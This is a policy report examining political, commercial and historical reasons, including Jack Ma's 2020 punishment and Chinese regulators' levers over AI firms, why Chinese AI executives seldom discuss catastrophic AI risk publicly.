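# Political limits on what Chinese technology executives can say publicly about AI risk

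## What Chinese AI executives say and leave unsaid about catastrophic risk

Heads of Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies rarely speak in public about catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death, an irreversible loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Several heads of leading American AI companies talk about it often. The Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, has wide powers over what Chinese businesspeople can safely say. These political limits may explain some of the executives' reticence, but so may low concern, commercial interest, or a belief that questions of this size are for the state to address.

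The contrast with American executives became clear in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development so that safeguards can catch up. In the passages that appear in NDTV's *Pause AI* (2026), he named the dangers as loss of control over AI systems, AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of his three-part plan, which gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, permanently. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that his company had been discussing pacing for weeks and would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Nolan's *More than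 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that staff and senior executives at those companies had already asked the US government in late July to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

Senior figures in China's AI sector "have generally not advocated slowing AI development as a safety measure", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. Executives could take catastrophic risk seriously and still think a slowdown futile or unfair. China's Foreign Ministry responded to American calls for a slowdown by warning against "fearmongering", and Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the telecommunications company Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

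### An unanswered request

The American congressman Ro Khanna asked three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, to join the American laboratories in pacing the frontier. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He thought Amodei's plan too weak, and a few days earlier he had called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement, in a video described in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) dates the request to about 17 September, the same day as Xu's remarks. None of the three companies had responded by Khanna's deadline of 22 September, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*.

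Khanna held a virtual hearing without them on 23 September, on a possible US–China pacing agreement. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) lists it among his China initiatives that month. At the end of September he wrote again, this time addressing the chief executives by name, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Eddie Wu of Alibaba and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. According to IANS, he asked whether the companies were developing systems that could recursively improve themselves, and what would stop humans from losing control of them. He also asked for their timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and for the superintelligence that might follow. Other questions covered emergency "kill switches", testing before release, whether that testing took place on machines cut off from outside networks, and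 whether the companies would accept independent inspections under a future treaty. VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), drawing on The Verge, adds that the companies did not answer The Verge's requests for comment either, and that Khanna conceded in the letter that full replies were unlikely.

Khanna treated the missing answers as a refusal and told the companies that each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty. That is a lot to infer from a missed deadline of about five days. His second letter also accused the recipients of involvement in human rights abuses, censorship and support for China's military, and a cautious lawyer in any country might have advised against replying. Several Chinese technology firms had already declined to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July. Observers cited in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to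 US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) said that decision reflected a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. The unanswered letters are therefore better evidence of how these companies deal with Congress than of what their leaders think about AI.

The companies do speak publicly when they choose to. American developers have accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot denied this explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. On pacing, the closest thing to a reply from inside the three firms came from a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models. NDTV Profit's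 *16 AI Models In One Month*, relaying Nikkei Asia, reports that he rejected the idea because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His reported objection was about who would benefit from a slowdown, and it does not show whether he thought advanced AI was dangerous.

### The companies and the Party-state

Khanna wrote to only three of the important firms. Fortune (2026) divides the Chinese AI sector into established technology companies, younger startups and some unexpected entrants, such as the phone maker Xiaomi. The established companies include Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing group that develops the Qwen models; Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat; Baidu, which built its business on internet search; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips.

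DeepSeek is the startup best known abroad, largely because of its cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to Fortune, so some of these rivals own stakes in others. Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and is listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax is another model developer of the same generation. Their products are widely used abroad. In a report on price competition, Fortune (2026) found that Chinese companies supplied six of the ten most-used models in mid-July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between AI models.

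Private owners and investors hold most of these companies, but private ownership gives a firm less independence in China than an American reader might expect. The Party stands above the government, the courts and the domestic press, so a company that falls out with the authorities has no neutral body to turn to. It also needs those authorities for ordinary business. Before a company can legally launch a public chatbot in China, it must complete a filing (*bei'an*, 备案) with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and generative AI, and meet the regulator's standards. Officials, in turn, draw on company expertise when they write technical rules. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the free distribution of Chinese models as a deliberate state strategy backed by state capital, though the committee's chairmen were arguing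 for American countermeasures. State money in a company gives its founder more to lose, but it does not by itself show that officials vet what the founder says.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese executives' statements about AI safety are hard to count because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", including political security, the protection of Party rule. An English translator has to choose between them, and the choice can make a statement about censorship look like one about AI escaping human control, or the reverse.

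In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a set of commitments on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, took the pledge as a sign that leading developers in China and America agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risk. In *How China Sees AI Safety*, Colville compared the pledge with standards that the CAC published three months later. Those standards require developers to write at least 2,000 test questions, update them every month and guard against 31 main risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A body closely involved in drafting the standards helped to write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human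 rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also tested models from companies that had signed the pledge or helped draft the standards. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed.

Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standards, and Colville concludes that they are probably a fair guide to what the pledge's language primarily meant. The overlap is some evidence for this reading but doesn't prove it, because a company can help write a content standard because its regulator expects it to and still have rogue systems in mind when it signs a pledge about testing.

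There is good evidence that official uses of *anquan* now cover both political control and catastrophic risk. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that experts drafted under the CAC's guidance, with Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. Control of political content remains central, but the drafters also discuss terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and they recommend circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of a system. Sheehan and Singer think the document was meant chiefly for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it harder to dismiss as diplomacy. A Chinese executive's promise to take *anquan* seriously therefore doesn't show, on its own, which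 danger the executive means. Counting every speech that mentions "AI safety" would overstate concern about catastrophic risk, while excluding every mention of *anquan* would miss some real concern about loss of control.

### What the outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has long pressed for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, publishes the best-known comparison of AI companies on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the reviewers worked mainly from published policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey of the companies. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the September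 exchange. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December and covered eight companies. Anthropic ranked first, with a C+ and a score of 2.67.

| Company | Grade and score, December 2025 | Result, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (US) | D, 1.10 | fourth | yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D, 1.12 | fifth | yes |
| Alibaba (China) | D−, 0.98 | sixth | no |
| xAI (US) | D, 1.17 | seventh, failing grade | no |
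| DeepSeek (China) | D, 1.02 | eighth, failing grade | no |
| Mistral (France) | not in that edition | last, failing grade | no |

The Chinese companies rank in the lower half, but in December two American firms were among the five that received a D or a D−, and all five scored within a fifth of a point of one another. The Future of Life Institute concluded from July's three failing grades, one each from the United States, China and Europe, that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Z.ai answered a foreign campaign group's questions about safety while xAI and Mistral did not, which suggests that Chinese companies do not uniformly refuse to discuss safety with outsiders.

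An overall grade is a poor guide to what a chief executive says, because it mostly reflects safety practice. It combines public communication with testing, safety frameworks, internal governance and much else, so a laboratory's score could be good or bad regardless of how much its leader says. xAI, for example, received a failing grade two months before Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, and the Future of Life Institute had already remarked that the reassuring public messages of xAI's leadership did not match the company's commercial conduct or its stance on legislation. In either country, what executives say can differ from what their companies do about safety.

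### Four positions behind the same silence

A chief executive who never mentions catastrophic risk in public may have no view on it, rather than a view they are hiding. Running an AI company gives them plenty of other things to think about, such as chips, prices and the next release, and government policy may not push them to consider the risk. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told Khanna's committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and mainly want to put AI to use. An executive in that environment could go years without having to decide whether a far more capable system might escape human control.

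Another executive may have a settled view and withhold it. Doing so because they expect punishment is self-censorship, but executives at companies anywhere also keep quiet for ordinary business reasons. Z.ai's shares fell by almost 30 per cent in Hong Kong when Moonshot released a competing model in July, and the head of a listed company under that kind of pressure might hesitate to speculate publicly about whether its product could end in disaster. Evidence that an executive is withholding a view therefore does not by itself show political pressure.

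An unconcerned executive, unlike one with no view, has considered the danger and judged it remote, exaggerated, or a problem for later systems. Nothing prevents such a person from saying so, and an open dismissal of the risk would be more informative than silence. It would still need careful interpretation, because a dismissal may also be the safest thing to say.

Finally, an executive may speak only in private, to colleagues, officials, or foreign experts. Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, and Colville notes that Zhipu regularly sends representatives to international gatherings on AI safety. Their attendance does not show what anyone said there, or whether the representatives spoke for the head of the company. Private remarks still differ from a view the executive has never voiced, because someone who heard them may later report them. They may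 also reach policymakers even if the executive says nothing in public.

These positions can overlap. A founder might censor himself in public because he speaks frankly to regulators in private, and two founders of one company might disagree. Khanna's letters would have received the same response whichever position an executive held. An executive with no view would have had little to say in a reply, an unconcerned one would have had little reason to write, and a worried one could have raised his concerns with almost anyone before a member of the US Congress.

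## How the punishment of outspoken businesspeople taught others caution, 2020 to 2023

People who think fear keeps Chinese executives quiet often cite Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, first. In October 2020 he criticised financial regulators at a conference in Shanghai. Ten days later the city's stock exchange halted the imminent listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, which would have been the largest share offering in history. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) argues that the founders of Chinese AI companies learned from several such cases, of which Ma's is the most famous, to leave the largest questions about the technology to the state. That argument depends on what happened to Ma, how far his speech caused it, and whether a lesson about finance applies to AI.

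### The speech and the halted listing

Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a meeting of bankers and regulators, on 24 October 2020. He was then the richest person in China and a member of the Communist Party, and Ant had set its share price the night before. He spent much of the speech arguing against caution. He said that reducing risk to zero was often the greatest risk of all, and that regulators could not run an airport the way they would run a railway station. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, to a club for the elderly, and said China had no financial system mature enough to have the problems those rules were designed to treat. He also said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral. He wanted them to judge borrowers by their data instead, which was Ant's business.

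Ma took some precautions. He told the audience that he had been torn about whether to speak, that he was more or less retired, and that they could forget his views if they made no sense. He also quoted Xi Jinping, China's leader, twice in support of his argument, but this did not make his criticism safe.

China's vice-president, Wang Qishan, had given nearly the opposite message in a recorded address to the same summit. He told the financial industry to avoid speculation and concentrate on preventing risk, according to *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020). Two days after Ma's speech, the Chinese financial magazine Caixin criticized him in an analysis headlined *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020).

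On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives to a joint interview. Caixin's *Financial Regulators Summon Jack Ma Ahead of Mega Listing* (2020) put Ant's planned share offering at $34.5 billion, while Elegant and Chandler gave $37 billion. The same day, the government published rules that would require Ant to fund at least 30 per cent of the consumer loans it arranged. Ant had been funding about 2 per cent, and banks supplied the rest.

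The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant then suspended the Hong Kong half of the offering. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the regulators' interview and a change in the rules for financial technology, without mentioning the speech, and concludes that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure.

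The offering would have valued Ant at around $315 billion and added an estimated $27 billion to Ma's fortune, according to Elegant and Chandler. Alibaba's market value also fell, from about $840 billion before the news to about $753 billion within days, a loss to shareholders roughly thirty times the fine the company later paid.

### The fines, and Ma's absence

Officials raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. On 10 April 2021 the market regulator fined the company 18.228 billion yuan, about $2.79 billion. Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021) reports that the fine equalled 4 per cent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China. The regulator also required compliance reports for the next three years, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2021).

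The campaign then spread beyond Ma's companies. On 13 April 2021 the market regulator and other agencies called in 34 large internet companies, including Tencent, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan. They gave the companies a month to correct their conduct and told them to promise publicly to obey the law. Managers at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu therefore have direct experience of the crackdown, while the founder of a later startup such as Moonshot knows it only as something that happened to other companies.

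In July 2023, the year Ma gave up control of Ant, regulators fined the company itself 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) quotes the securities regulator's accompanying statement that most of the outstanding problems in the platforms' financial businesses had been fixed and that officials would move to "normalised supervision".

Ma dropped out of sight after the speech, but for less time than the "five-year disappearance from public view" that Wang describes. DW's *Jack Ma reappears after government crackdown* (2021) says he addressed a group of rural teachers by video on 20 January 2021. Koetse (2021), who writes about Chinese social media, counted 88 days since his previous public appearance. His foundation confirmed to Fortune (2021) that he had taken part but would not say where he was. Even if the video is not counted, less than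 four years and four months passed between the speech and his prominent return in February 2025.

Jack Ma "largely withdrew from public life", as Reuters' *Chinese firms and their founders at Xi's symposium* (2025) puts it. He was completely absent for about three months, then kept a low profile for much longer. The public record does not establish whether officials ordered him to stay quiet or he judged it wise to.

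On 17 February 2025, Jack Ma sat in the front row while Xi addressed a symposium of private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Pony Ma of Tencent were in the same row, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. Six businessmen gave speeches, including the founder of Huawei and the head of Xiaomi, but not Jack Ma or Liang. Fortune (2025) reports that analysts saw the event as a symbolic end to the crackdown, although officials had stopped the burst of new regulation years earlier.

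### How much the speech caused

Reasonably direct evidence links the speech to the suspension. Reuters reported at the time that the speech had angered several senior regulators and set off a new round of investigations into Ant, which ended in the suspension. On 12 November 2020, The Wall Street Journal cited Chinese officials who said that Xi made the decision himself after Ma had infuriated government leaders, according to an extract in Slashdot's *China's President Xi Jinping Personally Pulled Plug on Jack Ma's Ant IPO*. The officials are anonymous, as sources on Chinese elite politics nearly always are, but the timing fits their account. The authorities let the offering proceed through pricing and order-taking, then stopped it within days of the speech.

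Regulators were arguably already moving against Ant and the other platforms before Jack Ma's speech, so the speech may have affected when they acted but not the outcome. That November, Chandler and McGregor (2020), in *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, disputed that wounded pride alone explained the suspension. Ant arranged loans on an enormous scale while banks carried nearly all the risk of default, which might have worried a regulator anywhere. Regulators had also warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as a bank, as Fortune (2020) reported on the day of the suspension. Officials published the 30 per cent rule nine days after the speech, which is very little time to draft a financial regulation from scratch.

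A later Wall Street Journal report, quoted at length in SinoInsider's *In Jack Ma’s Ant IPO, Political and Economic Problems Intertwine for Xi* (2021), gave another motive for stopping the listing. In the weeks before the planned listing, a central government investigation had reportedly found that Ant's prospectus obscured who owned the company. Well-connected investors, including a private equity firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin, held stakes through several layers of investment vehicles. The listing would have enriched families whom Xi regarded as potential rivals. If that is right, Ma might have lost the listing even if he had not publicly criticized the regulators.

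The objection applies with different force to the different things that happened to Ma and his companies.

| What happened | Official ground | Link to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the Ant listing, November 2020 | Regulatory interview and changed rules, which might leave Ant short of the listing conditions | Fairly strong for the timing, disputed for the decision itself |
| Alibaba fine, April 2021 | Forcing sellers to choose between Alibaba and a rival platform since 2015 | Uncertain, because the investigation followed the speech but concerned older conduct |
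| Ant fine, July 2023 | Illegal and irregular acts in previous years | Weak |
| Ma's retreat from public life | None | Strong in timing, unknown in motive |

Stricter rules for Ant were probably coming anyway, so Ma's criticism of regulators explains only part of why the state halted the listing. His speech probably did affect when the rules arrived and how harshly they were imposed. The timing mattered a great deal to Ma, because if the same rules had come out six months after the listing, Ant's new shareholders would have taken much of the loss and he would have kept a larger fortune.

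Wang's wider claim is harder to test. She writes that the authorities commonly make business executives disappear, and do so more often under Xi. Some of these executives, she writes, return quietly to work, while others go to prison or die in custody. She gives no names or figures for them. Apart from Ma, the only businesspeople she identifies as having been punished are executives of the AI company Manus, whom the government barred from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta. Anyone adding other detained or convicted businesspeople to the list would have to separate, as with Ma, what the person said, what the authorities formally alleged, and what evidence connects the two. An outspoken executive who goes to prison for fraud may have committed it, so the conviction alone does not show that the authorities were punishing speech.

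### How one case deters many people

People draw lessons from a punishment even when its cause is unsettled. The classic account of how they do so is *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay by the American China scholar Perry Link, which he later updated. It compares the Chinese state's power over speech to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. The snake rarely moves and never explains what it forbids, but the people below adjust their behaviour anyway, and after a while the adjustments feel natural to them. Link told an audience in Taipei in 2024 that the image grew out of his own unease when he talked to Party officials (Taipei Times, 2024).

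Link contrasts this with the Soviet Union, whose censors issued handbooks of forbidden phrases and employed a large bureaucracy to enforce them. China's leaders have mostly kept their prohibitions abstract and left each writer, editor or publisher to work out the risk. Link argues that this vagueness is useful to them, and gives the example of Gao Zhan, a Chinese sociologist living in America, whom the Chinese authorities arrested on a research trip and accused of spying. Other scholars could not tell what she had done that they had not, so any of them might be next. Most could have carried on with their work if they had known. Link describes a young professor who cancelled a research visit to China that summer because she did not know which subjects were dangerous, even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907.

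Link was writing mainly about scholars and journalists, and billionaires have lawyers, friends in government and other protections that a young professor lacks. But he thought such threats worked at least as well on foreign companies, which feared losing access to the Chinese market. The political scientist Molly Roberts told the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that China's censorship laws are ambiguous enough to be used against almost anyone who publishes. In practice, she said, the authorities use fear selectively, against prominent people and those with large followings. Those groups include some founders of technology companies.

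The political scientists Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid use the term "control parable" for a story about someone's punishment that teaches others where the unstated limits may lie. Colleagues tell one another what happened to a person who went too far and what that person should have done differently, so officials don't need to issue a warning themselves.

Ma's story works well as a means of control because people can draw so many lessons from it. One listener may conclude that it is unwise to insult regulators, another that the mistake was to do it just before a listing. Ma may also have become too rich or too famous abroad, or taken money from the wrong families. The authorities have never said which of these mattered, so a cautious founder has reason to avoid all of them. Commentators were offering their own interpretations within days. Elegant and Chandler quote one analyst who thought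 the regulators were telling Ma what his place was, and another, Paul Schulte, who said the lesson was not to mess with the regulator. Schulte added that this held anywhere in the world, and companies in most countries do think twice before attacking the agency that must approve their next transaction.

Stories about a punishment can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. A founder who believes that Ma vanished for five years will be more frightened than one who knows that he reappeared after 88 days in a video to teachers. Critics of the Chinese government may unintentionally add to this fear by repeating the exaggerated version. Link noticed something similar when the New York Times reported that China had barred him from the country. He was pleased at first because he thought the report would embarrass Beijing, but then he realized that security officials might be happy to have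 a credible newspaper publicize what happens to critics.

### A simple model of the choice to speak

The reasoning behind this kind of deterrence can be written as one inequality. An executive speaks only if

B > p × C

where B is the benefit the executive expects from speaking, p is the chance of punishment as the executive perceives it, and C is the cost of the punishment if it comes. The benefit might be public influence, a better reputation or a clear conscience. The cost might include a cancelled listing, a fine or detention. What counts is the perceived chance, which may be far from the true one.

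These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose 100 executives each want to make one remark. The authorities would certainly punish five of the remarks and ignore the other 95. Each executive would gain 2 units from speaking and lose 100 if punished.

If the limits are clear, the five of the 100 executives whose remarks are forbidden know it, and they stay silent because speaking would bring each of them a benefit of 2 and a certain loss of 100. The other 95 know that they are safe, so they speak.

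Now suppose the limits are vague. The same five remarks are forbidden, with the same punishment, but nobody can tell which five. Each executive sees a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 5. That is more than the benefit of 2, so all 100 stay silent, including the 95 whose remarks were allowed. The authorities do not have to punish anybody, so an outsider looking for punished speech would find none.

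In the model, vague limits silence more people than a clear rule only when the benefit of speaking is small compared with the punishment. If speaking were worth 10 units instead of 2, every executive facing vague limits would accept the expected loss of 5 and speak, including the five with forbidden remarks, whom a clear rule would have stopped. Link allows for this when he says clarity suits a state that wants to curb one specific kind of behaviour.

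A prominent case such as Ma's can raise an executive's estimates of both the severity and the likelihood of punishment, even if the authorities have become no stricter. An executive might raise the estimated severity from 100 to 300. At the 5 per cent chance of punishment under vague limits, the expected loss is then 15, which is enough to silence even those for whom speaking is worth 10. Or the executive might leave the severity at 100 but raise the estimated chance of punishment from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The expected loss then rises from 1 to 5, so someone for whom speaking is worth 2 would stop speaking.

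Publicly warning about catastrophic risk probably brings an executive little personal benefit. If the warning helped prevent a disaster, everyone would gain, but the executive would bear any punishment more or less alone. An executive who expected the warning to change nothing would expect even less benefit from giving it.

The model assumes that executives calculate, but Link argues, in part, that after some years they stop calculating and simply avoid certain subjects. Such a person may never form the opinion that a calculating executive would hide. The model also assumes that everyone has the same information, but a founder with good contacts in a ministry can ask them what is safe to say, or share an opinion with them instead of in public. Link observed that people could say nearly anything in private in the China he described, and speaking privately may be the sensible course for an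 executive with access to officials.

### From financial regulation to AI risk

Nobody punished Ma for warning about AI. He spoke about banks, lending and digital currencies, and the formal measures against his companies concerned listing rules, competition law and financial conduct. The Manus case concerned the sale of a company to a foreign buyer. Ma had earlier discussed AI in a public debate with Elon Musk, which Elegant and Chandler mention as an example of his celebrity and don't list among his clashes with the government. But debating AI is very different from warning that it might kill people.

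The penalties for speaking out are the part of the model that applies most easily to AI. Ma's case showed that wealth, fame, Party membership and an earlier place on the Party's list of honoured citizens could not protect a founder whom the leadership wanted to discipline, and that the damage could reach shareholders who had said nothing. The head of an AI company has similar things to lose, particularly if the company plans to go public. Liang might also risk the standing implied by his front-row seat in 2025.

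Ma's case is a much poorer guide to how likely an executive is to be punished for talking about AI risk. Ma told regulators to worry less about risk on the same day the vice-president told the same audience to worry more, and his wording made the regulators sound old and incompetent. An executive who warned that people might lose control of advanced AI would be asking for more caution, on a subject that experts working under the CAC's guidance have also written about, so it's hard to see why the warning should anger the same officials.

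Some warnings about AI would be more like Ma's speech, though. An executive might say that Chinese regulators do not understand the systems they approve, or that the national effort to spread AI through the economy is reckless. The first remark would challenge officials' competence, and the second a policy that Xi has endorsed. An executive who answered Ro Khanna's letters could also seem to take an American politician's side against Beijing. A founder who is unsure where a mild warning ends and criticism of policy begins may avoid both, much as the professor of Tang history decided not to travel.

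There is little direct evidence that AI founders reason this way. Wang writes that they have learned an "I know my place" mentality from experience. As examples, she cites Liang, who rarely gives interviews, and Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree and always says he builds humanoid robots because they make money. Their behavior fits the lesson of the parable, but Liang could simply be a private person and Wang Xingxing could simply be talking like a businessman. Neither has said that he had Ma in mind.

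## What an AI company needs from the Chinese state

Officials disciplined Jack Ma by halting his company's stock listing shortly before it was completed. The founder of an AI company depends on official decisions for much longer than a listing takes. The company needs state consent to launch a chatbot, list its shares or sell itself to a foreign buyer, and its leaders may need consent to travel. It also needs official goodwill when it looks for chips, investors and customers. An agency that disliked an executive's remarks could decide any of these matters against the company and give a purely technical reason. The last column below describes how this could happen, but none of the examples is a recorded response to talk of AI danger.

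| What the company needs | Who decides | Room for discretion | How displeasure could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing for a public AI service | CAC | wide, because the content rules are broad | more tests, a slow answer, a new inspection |
| Chips | central and local officials, suppliers | wide, because much of the pressure is informal | questions about foreign chips |
| State investment | government funds, state companies | as wide as any investor's | a smaller stake, or none |
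| Public customers | local governments, state companies | wide | the buyer picks a rival's model |
| Good relations with Party bodies and state shareholders | Party committee, state-appointed director | depends on the company and the share agreement | objections to a product or an appointment |
| Stock listing | exchange and securities regulator | considerable | further questions about the application |
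| Foreign investment or sale | National Development and Reform Commission and other ministries | wide, on national security grounds | a review, or an order to undo the deal |
| Foreign travel | government agencies that keep a list of important people | wide | a late or refused approval |

### Permission to launch

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the filing system to a March 2022 CAC regulation on the algorithms that choose what people see online. Officials worried at the time that personalised feeds were displacing the news stories the Party wanted people to read. The regulation set up a compulsory register of algorithms, which the CAC later adapted for generative AI.

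In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their models' answers, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The final measures, published that July, adopted many of the suggestions. A standards committee associated with the CAC then wrote detailed requirements that were still burdensome but easier to meet. So companies can win changes from their regulator, at least when they lobby discreetly and object that a rule is unworkable.

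A developer first assesses its own model, using test questions like those Colville examined, and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office. That office can then test the model before the national office decides. Singer and Sheehan report that specialist CAC teams have audited companies, focusing heavily on how their models answer politically sensitive questions. Companies completed filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. That pace suggests that a company that follows the content rules can usually expect to pass. But the totals exclude failed and withdrawn applications, so they are weak evidence of how the CAC treats a developer it distrusts.

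The 2022 regulation required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Singer and Sheehan consider this rule too vague to enforce, but a regulator could still invoke it against a troublesome company.

The CAC can also inspect a company after launch. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a Gizmodo report of 23 September that the agency was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' prompts to Claude. The deadline for both companies to answer a letter from the American congressman Ro Khanna had expired the day before. Nothing connects the two events, but a company under inspection by its main regulator has an additional reason not to reply.

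### Chips and customers

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. Beijing has encouraged technology companies to rely more on Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, according to Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives*. Chinese makers now hold 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, according to data from the research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

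The encouragement can amount to a requirement. *Mandate of AI*, by the technology writer afraw, describes a tour of almost every major Chinese laboratory in the spring of 2026. When asked whether his company used Huawei chips, one founder said that it was required to buy them but didn't use them. This is a single anonymous remark, and he did not say who imposed the requirement. If he was right, his company complies outwardly but leaves the chips unused, which officials could later hold against it.

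State customers became more important as private funding shrank. Singer and Sheehan report that venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, partly because officials wanted to show the national leadership that they were keeping up. Liaoning province set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027.

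A local government that becomes wary of a founder can choose another supplier without giving a reason. DeepSeek has less to lose from this than its number of government projects might suggest, because customers can run its open-weight models without paying the company. A developer that sells access to a closed model has more to lose. The provinces also compete with one another for AI businesses, so a company that falls out with one might still be welcome in another, unless Beijing itself is displeased.

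### Party committees, golden shares and listings

China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate inside them, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever there are at least three Party members. Almost any sizeable AI company will therefore have one. Its role varies widely. In a private company, the branch may organise study sessions and have little to do with the product, or it may include senior managers and give officials a regular way to pass on their wishes. A branch's existence is therefore weak evidence that anyone vets the founder's speeches.

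A special-management share, usually called a golden share, gives the state a more definite role. A state-backed investor buys a small stake, often 1 per cent, and receives disproportionate rights, such as a seat on the board. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and appointed a director. Singer and Sheehan list such board seats among the ways the Party reasserted its power over technology companies during the crackdown. A state-appointed director can object to a product, a budget or an appointment in an ordinary board meeting, and outsiders are unlikely to hear about it.

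A company that wants to list in Shanghai must satisfy the stock exchange, which reviews the application, and the national securities regulator, which registers it. A mainland company that lists in Hong Kong also files with the mainland regulator. The exchange or the regulator can delay a listing by months by asking another round of questions, and a company can lose its approval after investors have ordered their shares, as Ant did.

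Several AI founders are now approaching this stage. Unitree filed for a Shanghai listing that would raise about $610 million, according to afraw. Liang Wenfeng once said he was in no hurry to take DeepSeek public, but *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) relays market reports that the company plans to submit a prospectus by the end of 2026 and begin trading in Shanghai in 2027.

### The Manus case

In 2026 the authorities used two of these powers, over foreign sales and over travel, against the founders of the AI company Manus. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022. In March 2025 it launched the Manus agent, software that carries out tasks with many steps, such as research or coding, with little supervision. It quickly became popular in China and Silicon Valley, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in the company.

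Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025, but accounts differ on how much of the company stayed in China. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, citing media reports, says Manus ended all services and operations in China. Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* says it kept engineering and research teams in Beijing and Wuhan. If it did, Chinese officials had a stronger claim that they could still regulate its technology.

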